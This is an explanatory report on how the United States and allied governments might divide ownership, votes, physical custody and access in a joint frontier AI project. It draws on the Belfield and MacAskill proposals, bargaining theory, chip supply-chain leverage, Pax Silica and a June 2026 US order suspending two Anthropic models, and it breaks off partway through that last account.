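# How the United States and its allies would share control of a joint AI project

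## What would a joint AI project be, and what would its members bargain over?

A joint AI project would be a single programme in which the United States and several allied governments pay for and oversee the development of the most capable AI systems. No such project exists as of December 2026. Private companies build those systems, the strongest of them American, and governments cooperate on things that fall well short of building a model together. Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on securing AI supply chains, had 24 members by June 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).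 IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes an October initiative to speed up science with AI and widen researchers' access to computing.

A few researchers have nonetheless worked out what a joint project might look like. Much of the difficulty in their designs concerns control: who would own the project, who would make decisions, where the computers would be located, and who could use the resulting AI.

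### What frontier AI is, and what it costs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between the units to improve the model's outputs. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet.

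Compute is shorthand for the chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The argument for states pooling money starts from that bill. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected AI to follow particle physics. Accelerators outgrew the budgets of research groups, then of universities, then of small European countries, so European states built CERN, a shared physics laboratory. A frontier training run cost $10–100 million in 2024, with the price of the hardware spread over its working life, and on past trends would cost $10–100 billion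 within a decade. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. By 2030 a single run might need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. *The finances of AI*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the industry's spending, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, which fits Belfield's "hundreds of billions".

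Spending has since grown much as Belfield expected, but private investors have supplied the money. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, and capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. This weakens the CERN argument considerably, because physicists turned to governments when nobody else would pay, while AI companies can raise private money, at least for now. The argument could become stronger again if costs keep climbing. William MacAskill, whose proposal comes next, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

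A government estimating the cost of its own entry should also count more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A follower can avoid much of that expense by learning from the leader's results, but a joint project that aimed to lead would have to bear it.

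### Two proposals

Belfield, then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" in a paper dated September 2024 that went online in July 2025. Its members would be the United States, Britain, some EU and NATO countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, together with the leading Western AI and chip companies. They would start with a pilot of one jointly bought cluster and one frontier model. If that worked, they would pay for the next generation, and eventually they would draw in the remaining private projects by giving the partnership priority access to the most advanced chips. Belfield mainly hopes the partnership would have a clear lead. The members make nearly all advanced chips, so no rival could easily catch them, and a project without a close rival can take the time to test its systems properly.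 Belfield also argues that several democratic governments acting together would have more legitimacy than one government or one company, and that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since the United States could hardly persuade all its partners to join one in secret.

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" (January 2026) is named after the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, the research organisation that published the plan, explains the motive in *AGI and World Government*: if AI progress accelerates sharply enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill therefore has two main aims, set out in Forethought's *What an international project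 to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project should have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and no single country should end up in control of what it produces. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to keep open the possibility of China joining. Belfield, by contrast, includes Taiwan and excludes China for fear of espionage.

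The core idea in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give the allies real influence over a few decisions and leave the day-to-day running of the project to the United States. The same page describes most of the series as work in progress on a line of research that its authors do not currently plan to pursue. MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, but says he has grown more hesitant since the first draft, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

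### Would it be a good idea?

Belfield used seven properties to rank three ways of building advanced AI: a project run by private companies, one run by a single national government, and a US-led allied project.

| Properties | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy, safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding races, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
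| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria and last on feasibility. These ranks are one author's judgement, and adding them up would be a mistake, because the other six criteria matter only if the project gets started.

The five first places all come largely from having several governments inside the project, able to object to a reckless decision or at least to know about it. But Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the decisions, rather than the members deciding by vote or consensus. It would notify or consult the others, who could complain and, as a last resort, leave. The safety and restraint that the table credits to the allied project therefore depend on how much an ally's departure would hurt the United States. If it would hurt very little, the allied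 project would resemble the national one.

MacAskill and Belfield both concede that including more governments has drawbacks. It would add bureaucracy, which MacAskill fears could let competitors overtake the project or lead it to handle dangerous systems incompetently. It would also add people who might leak or steal. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb. Belfield proposes putting the machines in the United States under American security, which would address the risk of leaks and give the host still more control.

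The most serious objection is that a joint project would concentrate power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, two of MacAskill's colleagues, have pressed it hardest. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they concluded that merging the West's AI projects would probably do net harm, though they stressed how uncertain they were. They argue that competing projects have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems widely, while a monopoly could withhold them. A single project would also work more closely with the White House than several would, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Hadshar and Davidson also doubted the supposed gains. China might respond to a merger by speeding up its own work, and although a single project might be harder to steal from than five, it would also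 attract more determined attempts.

Hadshar and Davidson were comparing one project with several, whoever ran it, so allied participation addresses only part of their worry. One president would find it harder to capture a project with nine governments in it than a purely American one, but the project would still be a monopoly. MacAskill wants a monopoly above all, because a project with rivals cannot safely pause. Hadshar and Davidson's main disagreement with him is over whether written limits would still bind a project once it had very powerful AI. They had seen no plan that came close to guaranteeing that the limits would hold.

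### The companies that own the models

Epoch AI counts five private laboratories at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Any joint project would first have to bring some of them in, because governments do not have frontier AI of their own to share.

Buying the leading AI companies looks close to impossible. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At those prices, the two would cost more than $3 trillion. Seizing the companies would provoke lawsuits and fierce political resistance, and Belfield adds that the US government has had little interest or practice in large nationalisations for decades. Belfield's title includes "public-private"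 because the companies would join for the chance to profit. MacAskill would have the project hire one or more of them as contractors and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Other companies could invest. All members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

It would be hard to get companies to accept that last condition. A laboratory that failed to win the contract would have to give up the most valuable part of its business, and one that can already raise tens of billions privately needs government money less. The US government's current agreement with the companies requires far less of them. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent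 board oversight, but Basu describes it as industry self-regulation. The accord gives the US government no share in any model, and therefore no share to divide with allies such as Canada or Japan.

### Four kinds of control

If the companies did join, the members would still have to agree on what "sharing control" meant, because the phrase covers at least four separate things.

- **Ownership and profit:** who holds the equity, receives the returns and owns the intellectual property.
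- **Votes:** who decides what the project trains, when it releases a model and which rules the model follows.
- **Physical custody:** whose territory the data centres stand on and who holds the weights, and so who could switch the machines off, copy the model or seize it.
- **Access:** who may use the finished model, and on what terms.

Suppose Canada paid a tenth of the cost of a joint project and received a tenth of the profits and votes, but all the data centres were in Texas and Canadians used the model over the internet. If the US government ordered the operator to stop serving foreign users, nobody in Canada could use the model, even though Canada would still own its tenth and could still cast its votes.

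Under the proposals, a party can have some of the four without the rest. Companies that invest in MacAskill's project would own equity and collect profits but have no vote. His voting rules favour the United States on everyday matters and constrain it on major ones, and his siting rules put half the computing on American soil. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and got almost nothing in return. Belfield recounts that the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

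Access can also be stronger or weaker. In Belfield's first option, users in every member state would send their requests to a central service. In the second, the project would securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which would run the model themselves, much as a central plant might enrich uranium for power stations abroad. The first option protects better against theft, but the operator can end the service at any time. A country that holds the weights and has enough compute at home can keep running the model during a dispute, although it would still depend on the project for the next model.

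### What each side has without a deal

How much of each kind of control an ally could get depends on its outside option, meaning what it would have if the talks failed. A party with a good outside option can turn down poor terms. The United States could keep relying on its private companies or start its own government project. The allies could keep buying American services or try to build a project together. Belfield sketches such a project, with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia, and calls it very much a second best. It might still be credible enough to make the United States take the allies' demands seriously.

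That alternative has a weakness unrelated to AI. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace American protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it. Scholars of alliances call this the fear of abandonment, which means being left without an ally's help or technology when it is needed. The opposite fear is entrapment, in which an ally draws a state into a conflict or policy that it does not want. This could happen under MacAskill's plan, because members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that refused the project's limits on training, and China might well be one of them. A Japanese government that feared abandonment would have good reason to tie itself closely to the project, but closer ties would make it harder to refuse if the United States asked it to give up Chinese customers.

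## What could each side withhold from the other?

How well each side would do without a deal depends partly on what the other would still supply. An American project would be worth less to Washington without Taiwanese chips, and an allied project would be worth less without American ones. Each side can therefore get better terms by threatening to withhold supplies if the talks fail, as long as the threat is believable and carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

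### What a threat is worth

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two parties might divide something that they can only create together. He set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as wasting nothing and giving identical shares to parties in identical positions. The only division that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options, meaning what each would get without a deal. Where the value divides like money, each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus, which is whatever the joint project is worth beyond the two outside options combined.

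In an invented example, a joint project is worth 100, the United States alone could get 70, and the allies alone could get 5. The surplus from cooperating is 100 − 70 − 5 = 25. If the two sides split it equally, the United States gets 70 + 12.5 = 82.5 and the allies get 5 + 12.5 = 17.5. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with different outside options.

| Case | US alone | Allies alone | Surplus | US gets | Allies get |
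|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 5 | 25 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| Allies can withhold inputs at no cost to themselves | 50 | 5 | 45 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| Allies have a better project of their own | 70 | 15 | 15 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Withholding costs the allies 20 as well | 50 | −15 | 65 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| US can withdraw protection, costing the allies 30 and itself 10 | 60 | −25 | 65 | 92.5 | 7.5 |

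If *u* is the American outside option and *a* is the allies', the allies get (100 + *a* − *u*)/2, so only the gap between the two numbers matters. The allies gain half a point for each point they take off the American option or add to their own. In the fourth row, withholding hurts the allies as much as it hurts the United States, so the split does not change. A threat improves a side's share only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more, and in the last row the United States gains for this reason.

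Real talks would differ from this model in several ways, most of which favour Washington. Nash's model treats the allies as a single party, whereas the United States could offer South Korea better terms in return for abandoning a joint position with the Netherlands. The model also assumes that each side would carry out its threat, which a negotiator would doubt. It ignores the effect of delay, though a country whose companies pull further ahead every month has less reason to settle quickly. Control is also harder to divide than money, because a government either has a veto over releasing an AI model's weights or it does not. Finally, the model leaves out China, although for Japan or Taiwan the worst result of a quarrel with Washington might be what China gained from it.

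### What the United States holds

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* shows that they had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. The chips are also largely American designs, and Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

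The gap in investment and notable models is similar. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate of $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and forecasts that the same five companies will spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It also cites a count by South Korea's science ministry, which found that the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

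Of these assets, the allies could most easily replace the models. Brookings notes that Chinese developers publish the weights of systems close to the frontier, which anyone can run at very low cost. Ministries that joined a US-led project out of fear of China would be unlikely to want such a model in a power grid or a hospital, but they could use it for a lot of ordinary work. The chips would be harder to replace, because no ally designs any that could take the place of Nvidia's at scale.

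The US government can also act very quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its leading models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the order 18 days later. No allied government had to approve the order, and none could have kept the service running.

Using this power makes it harder to keep over time. In a paper on networks and structural power, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a country at the centre of a network keeps its power only while the others think that belonging is worth the risk of coercion, a balance he calls a "sweet spot". The central country therefore has to convince them that it will use coercion only in exceptional circumstances. A cut-off that lasted 18 days did the allies little direct harm, but it gave every government that depends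 on American models a reason to look for a second supplier.

Allies have no alternative to American defence guarantees. Belfield doubts that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to East Asia instead. European governments have a similar worry on a smaller scale. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the reach of American export rules could deepen fears that a country which disobeyed them would face tariffs or lose access to weapons and intelligence. If the United States withdrew its protection, it would lose bases and influence, but the country left exposed would probably lose more. The last row of the table shows a crude version of this comparison.

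### What the allies hold

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, and no one appears close to replacing it. China has a strong incentive to try, but its own production of lithography equipment meets only about 1% of its needs, according to CSIS. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 535 machines sold that year, few enough that a single licensing office could hold up all of them.

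A Dutch embargo on the United States would nevertheless miss most of the factories that make its AI chips. American customers supplied only about 16% of ASML's revenue in 2025, because the factories that make Nvidia's chips are mainly in Taiwan. To stop those chips, the Netherlands would have to cut off Taiwan as well. Even then, the factories could keep using the machines they already own until they needed parts or repairs, so the embargo would work slowly and would mostly prevent expansion.

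Taiwan could do damage much sooner by withholding chips. It makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, according to Insurance Journal (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, Stanford HAI reports. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so most of the capacity in use at the end of any year is less than a year old. If American capacity grows at about that rate, a twelve-month halt in deliveries would leave the United States with roughly 30% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a six-month halt would leave it with about 55%.

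That makes TSMC the allies' most powerful asset and also the hardest to use. Insurance Journal names AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Nvidia and Qualcomm as customers, and all five are American. If Taiwan withheld chips, it would cut off its best customers and antagonise the country it relies on for protection against China. MacAskill's plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, so the founding allies would have to threaten an American chip shortage without the partner that could most directly cause one.

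South Korea comes closest to filling that gap. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung lead in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that holds the model's weights while it runs. CSIS describes the US domestic supply of memory chips as highly limited and expects the current shortage to last well into the 2030s. Prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. With memory already scarce, the American competitor Micron could hardly make up for the loss of the Korean firms. Huawei's position suggests how much foreign memory matters. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory that share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

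The United States also exports chips to South Korea and Taiwan. American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that the United States has a surplus in chips with South Korea and roughly balanced chip trade with Taiwan. These figures probably understate American dependence, because Korean memory often goes to Taiwan first and reaches American data centres inside finished Nvidia products. Still, if South Korea withheld chips and Washington responded by doing the same, South Korea would immediately lose chip imports.

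Japan supplies wafers, chemicals and production equipment from companies such as Tokyo Electron. In 2019 it restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, another American ally. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Japan had reminded South Korea of its dependence, and lost some of its leverage as a result. This is only one case, and chemicals are easier to copy than lithography machines.

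Withholding the allies' other assets would be a weaker threat. Britain and Canada have researchers, but people can move, and many of the best already work for American companies without leaving home, as Google DeepMind's staff in London do. Canada, France and the Nordic countries have cheap electricity, according to Belfield, but a French reactor can't power a data centre in Texas, so withholding its output would not hurt an American project that had never planned to use it. In Nash's formula, the electricity instead improves the allies' own fallback, by making an allied project a little more plausible. MacAskill sees less value even in that, and thinks electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries.

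The European Union's market gives it influence, and Brookings acknowledges that access to it has changed how large American technology companies behave. But fining these companies or regulating their products is very different from shutting them out. A closure would immediately disrupt European hospitals and banks that run on American cloud services, while the companies would lose one market among several. Brussels can make its market more expensive to serve without doing itself much harm, but closing it would be more like the fourth row of the table.

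### When a bottleneck becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of coercion weaponized interdependence. Their theory, as the reference article *Weaponized interdependence* summarises it, concerns networks in which money, data or goods pass through a few central hubs. A state with political authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The Foreign Affairs article *The Weaponized World Economy*, written after a June 2025 "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing, argues that other countries are now using the United States' own methods against it.

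Edward Fishman, who wrote the book *Chokepoints*, gave the Brussels Economic Security Review a simpler test than Farrell and Newman's, which is whether one country dominates an area of the economy with few substitutes, if any. ASML easily passes that test, but the Netherlands only partly meets Farrell and Newman's condition about political authority. The Dutch government shares its authority over ASML with Washington, because ASML depends on American parts and the US Commerce Department uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule to claim jurisdiction over some foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology.

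The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would extend the American share. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip-making tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American rules to their equipment. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill covers foreign products that use American "software, technology, or components", though it allows a waiver if negotiators need more time. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* names ASML and Tokyo Electron as the main companies affected.

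The Dutch government has objected strongly to a US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. A ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington in June to lobby against the bill and was working with Brussels, while American lawmakers hoped to attach it to the defence bill that Congress was due to take up in December. If the ASML bill passes, the Netherlands will ask the United States not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report relayed by China's state-run *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs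 on ASML*).

Neither Quell nor Ma reports any threat to stop selling machines to American customers. This is about as favourable a test as the allies could ask for, because a government with a near-perfect monopoly faces a direct challenge to its authority over that monopoly. So far it has responded by lobbying, though countermeasures may still turn out to mean more than that. The earlier record points the same way. The Netherlands restricted exports of some older machines to China in 2023, and CSIS attributes Dutch and Japanese controls of this kind partly to American pressure.

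Part of the explanation may be that using a bottleneck invites retaliation from more than one country. In 2025 the Dutch government took back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, partly under American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages of cheap, old chips shut down Honda facilities in Mexico. After that, a Dutch cabinet would think hard before withholding the world's most advanced chipmaking machines from its most powerful ally.

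### Would the allies carry out a threat?

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, lists threats that might persuade the United States to accept an international project. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold processors or EUV machines, or supply China instead. Governments could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. They could also buy up chips and promise to use them only in a joint project, or start a rival programme. The most extreme threats are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today.

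A threat to supply China looks least believable from the East Asian allies, which would be arming the country they most fear. Supplying China would make commercial sense for ASML, since the country provided 27% of its revenue in 2025 by CSIS's figure, well above the American share. But ASML expects China's share to fall to around 20% in 2026, and the company is having its best year yet. Quell reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, driven by demand for AI. American technology companies are paying for much of that growth, so the Netherlands has more to lose from a break with them than it had a year ago.

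If allied governments banned their citizens from working for American projects, the ban would fall hardest on the researchers themselves. A British engineer in California could give up the job or apply for an American passport, and the British government could do little to stop the second. MacAskill's gentler version of the argument seems stronger. Even without any government threat, foreign researchers might become reluctant to help build AGI if they expected the United States to use it to dominate everyone else, and a joint project would reassure them.

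MacAskill defends the list mainly by arguing that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the project would require so little of the United States. The arithmetic is sound. If Washington sees a one-in-ten chance that the allies would inflict a loss of 20, it should be willing to give up as much as 2 to avoid that risk. But it is doubtful that the concessions are so small. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would still decide most questions, but it would need allied consent to release weights, deploy a model or set the basic rules that the model follows. A president who believed that AGI would settle the balance of power for decades would not consider these concessions minor.

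MacAskill also expects governments to go much further once they believe AGI is close, since they would then risk "total disempowerment". That seems right, but the same belief would also make the United States more willing to retaliate and leave less time for slow threats to work. Withholding a lithography machine today reduces the supply of chips only once the factory waiting for it would have opened. If AGI were two years away, a Dutch embargo might make almost no difference, while a halt in Taiwanese processors or Korean memory would be felt within months. The allies that could do damage quickly are therefore the ones that rely most on American troops, while the Netherlands, which is somewhat freer to say no, could do damage only slowly.

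Belfield claims that America's need for allied resources gives the allies leverage. He argues that if they put those resources into a project of their own, they would at least slow an American project relative to China, and that Washington would rather include them than lose its lead. The main difficulty is that slowing the American project would also hurt the allies, who would consider a Chinese victory even worse than the United States winning alone. Belfield's own objection about East Asian defence makes that harm greater. His argument works best if Washington expects the allies to stall, because delayed licences, reluctant companies and cancelled visits would all slow a project without giving the White House a clear reason to retaliate.

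Brookings warns that even a mild attempt by the middle powers (advanced economies other than the United States and China) to build shared AI capacity might lead Washington to put licence conditions on advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use tariffs on semiconductors or apply pressure through security ties. It advises the allies not to use their own positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so would bring on the confrontation they want to avoid. Instead, it recommends making the mutual dependence visible, so that everyone has a reason for restraint. This is sensible advice for protecting what the allies already have, but it is less helpful to a government trying to get something new, such as a veto, from a partner that is content with things as they are.

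### Moving the factories home

Any leverage the allies have now may not last, because the United States is trying to reduce its dependence on them. Congress has subsidised TSMC and others to build American factories under the CHIPS Act, President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs on imported chips, and Asian partners have pledged large investments. Progress has been slow. One TSMC plant in Arizona is operating, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes continuing trouble with training, permits and suppliers, and suggests that Arizona is a long way from being able to replace Taiwan. According to Belfield, TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan.

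Even partial success would weaken the allies' bargaining position. If new American factories halved the damage from withheld inputs in the earlier example, from 20 points to 10, the allies' share would fall from 27.5 to 22.5. The allies would therefore do better to trade their leverage for written rights before the factories open than to save it for a crisis.

Taiwan has the most to lose from this shift, while the Netherlands and Japan might gain. A factory in Arizona needs EUV machines, wafers and chemicals just as one in Taiwan does, so once the chips are made in the United States, a Dutch or Japanese embargo on the country would disrupt their production. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists specialising in one part of the AI supply chain among four strategies open to middle powers. They would probably gain the most bargaining power with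 Washington by specialising in products that an American chip factory would still have to import.

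## How has the United States treated its allies' access to AI so far?

Since the summer of 2025 the US government has urged its allies to buy American AI, and in June 2026 it showed that it could cut off their access to some of it overnight. The European Union asked that month for a guarantee of future access and did not get one. So far the allies have only been customers, and none has put money or chips into a common programme that would give it a stronger claim. Still, how the US has treated them as customers is the closest thing to evidence of how it would treat junior partners in a joint project.

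### The export programme

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It included a scheme to help American companies sell the "full stack" of AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications, so that other countries would have less reason to buy from China. The scheme, now called the American AI Exports Program, was still getting started a year later. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the Commerce Department spent April to June 2026 inviting groups of companies to propose ready-made packages. In July it announced 78 applications. Officials said this was more than expected, while former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected.

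The winning groups become eligible for financing support, easier export licences and diplomatic help in closing deals. In return, at least 51% of the value of the hardware should be American-made, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. No group may include a Chinese company or use a Chinese open-weight model. It is unclear how strict the hardware rule will be. A package built around Nvidia processors uses chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so it might fall short of 51% unless the department counts American design work as manufacturing.

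Foreign companies can join as suppliers, but to lead on hardware or models they need an exemption as a "national champion enterprise", which covers only their home country. GPPi gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could supply the models for a package sold in France if American companies supplied the other layers. Mistral could not lead on models in a package for Germany or Japan. The criteria for choosing the groups and granting the exemptions are vague, which leaves the decisions largely to the department's discretion.

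The programme offers mainly access, which is one of the four kinds of control that members of a joint project would bargain over. A buyer might also get a data centre on its own territory, though not necessarily the model's weights. Buyers get no share in the developer and no vote on what it trains.

GPPi considers two interpretations of the programme and thinks the truth is probably a mixture. The first is that the administration has no coherent plan. The Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House science office appear to disagree about how to deal with partners, and the administration's wish to promote exports conflicts with its wish to control them. The second is that the programme is an aggressive tool of trade policy. Washington could, for example, let a country have restricted chips only if it also bought American technology at every other layer.

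Europe may not be the main target in either case. GPPi expects much of the effort to go into contestable markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies are already strong. The European companies Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed interest in the programme when the Commerce Department asked for comments, so a European government that treated it purely as a threat would meet resistance from its own industry.

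### What Pax Silica commits its members to

The language of Pax Silica, a separate State Department initiative on supply chains, is much more about partnership. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), which counts 25 signatories by August 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America instead counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

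MacAskill wants nine states to found a joint project. All but Canada and New Zealand are members of the Pax Silica consortium, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Canada attended the launch as a guest, and Bean reports that critics have objected to its exclusion.

In the sentence of the declaration that matters most to an ally worried about access, the signatories promise that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They do not define a trusted partner, specify who decides who qualifies, or provide for notice before a partner loses access. The promise is also mutual, so on paper the Netherlands agrees to try to supply lithography machines, just as the United States agrees to try to supply models.

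The Pax Silica declaration has at least two versions. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the December 2025 text, and the Lithuanian government's website has a milder version titled *Pax Silica Declaration*.

| Subject | December 2025 | Version on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
| Networks to build | "only trusted" ones, free from control by countries of concern | "trusted" ones |
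| Protecting sensitive technology | "coordinating the enforcement" of each member's policies | "cooperation on the enforcement" of them |
| President Trump's call for US leadership | Included | Removed |
| Access for trusted partners | "will endeavor to provide" | Unchanged |

The changes would mostly help a government that did not want to sign a document aimed at China. "Excessive" dependencies could even include dependence on the United States. But the drafters left the promise of access as weak as before.

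The declaration is not legally binding. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that the European Commission checked this with the State Department and described the text as a political statement. At a Washington summit on 25 June 2026, 35 countries also signed a statement on "AI opportunity". The signatories favour "pro-innovation" regulation, plan to expand access to computing, and will explore exporting AI technology together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

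Bean, who supports the initiative, finds few tangible results so far. They include a training scheme with Stanford University, a pilot project for checking cargo in Panama and plans for an industrial park in the Philippines. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would pay for less than 1% of a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

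Bean describes Pax Silica as "hub-and-spoke" because its members share a declaration but make individual deals with Washington. This suits the United States, which can offer each partner different terms. A joint project with common voting rules would work in almost the opposite way, and members have had no practice at that through Pax Silica so far.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was a version of the same model with safeguards to stop the public from using those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

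Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models kept working. The government did not warn customers or exempt allied governments.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the warning came from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, whose researchers had found the method.

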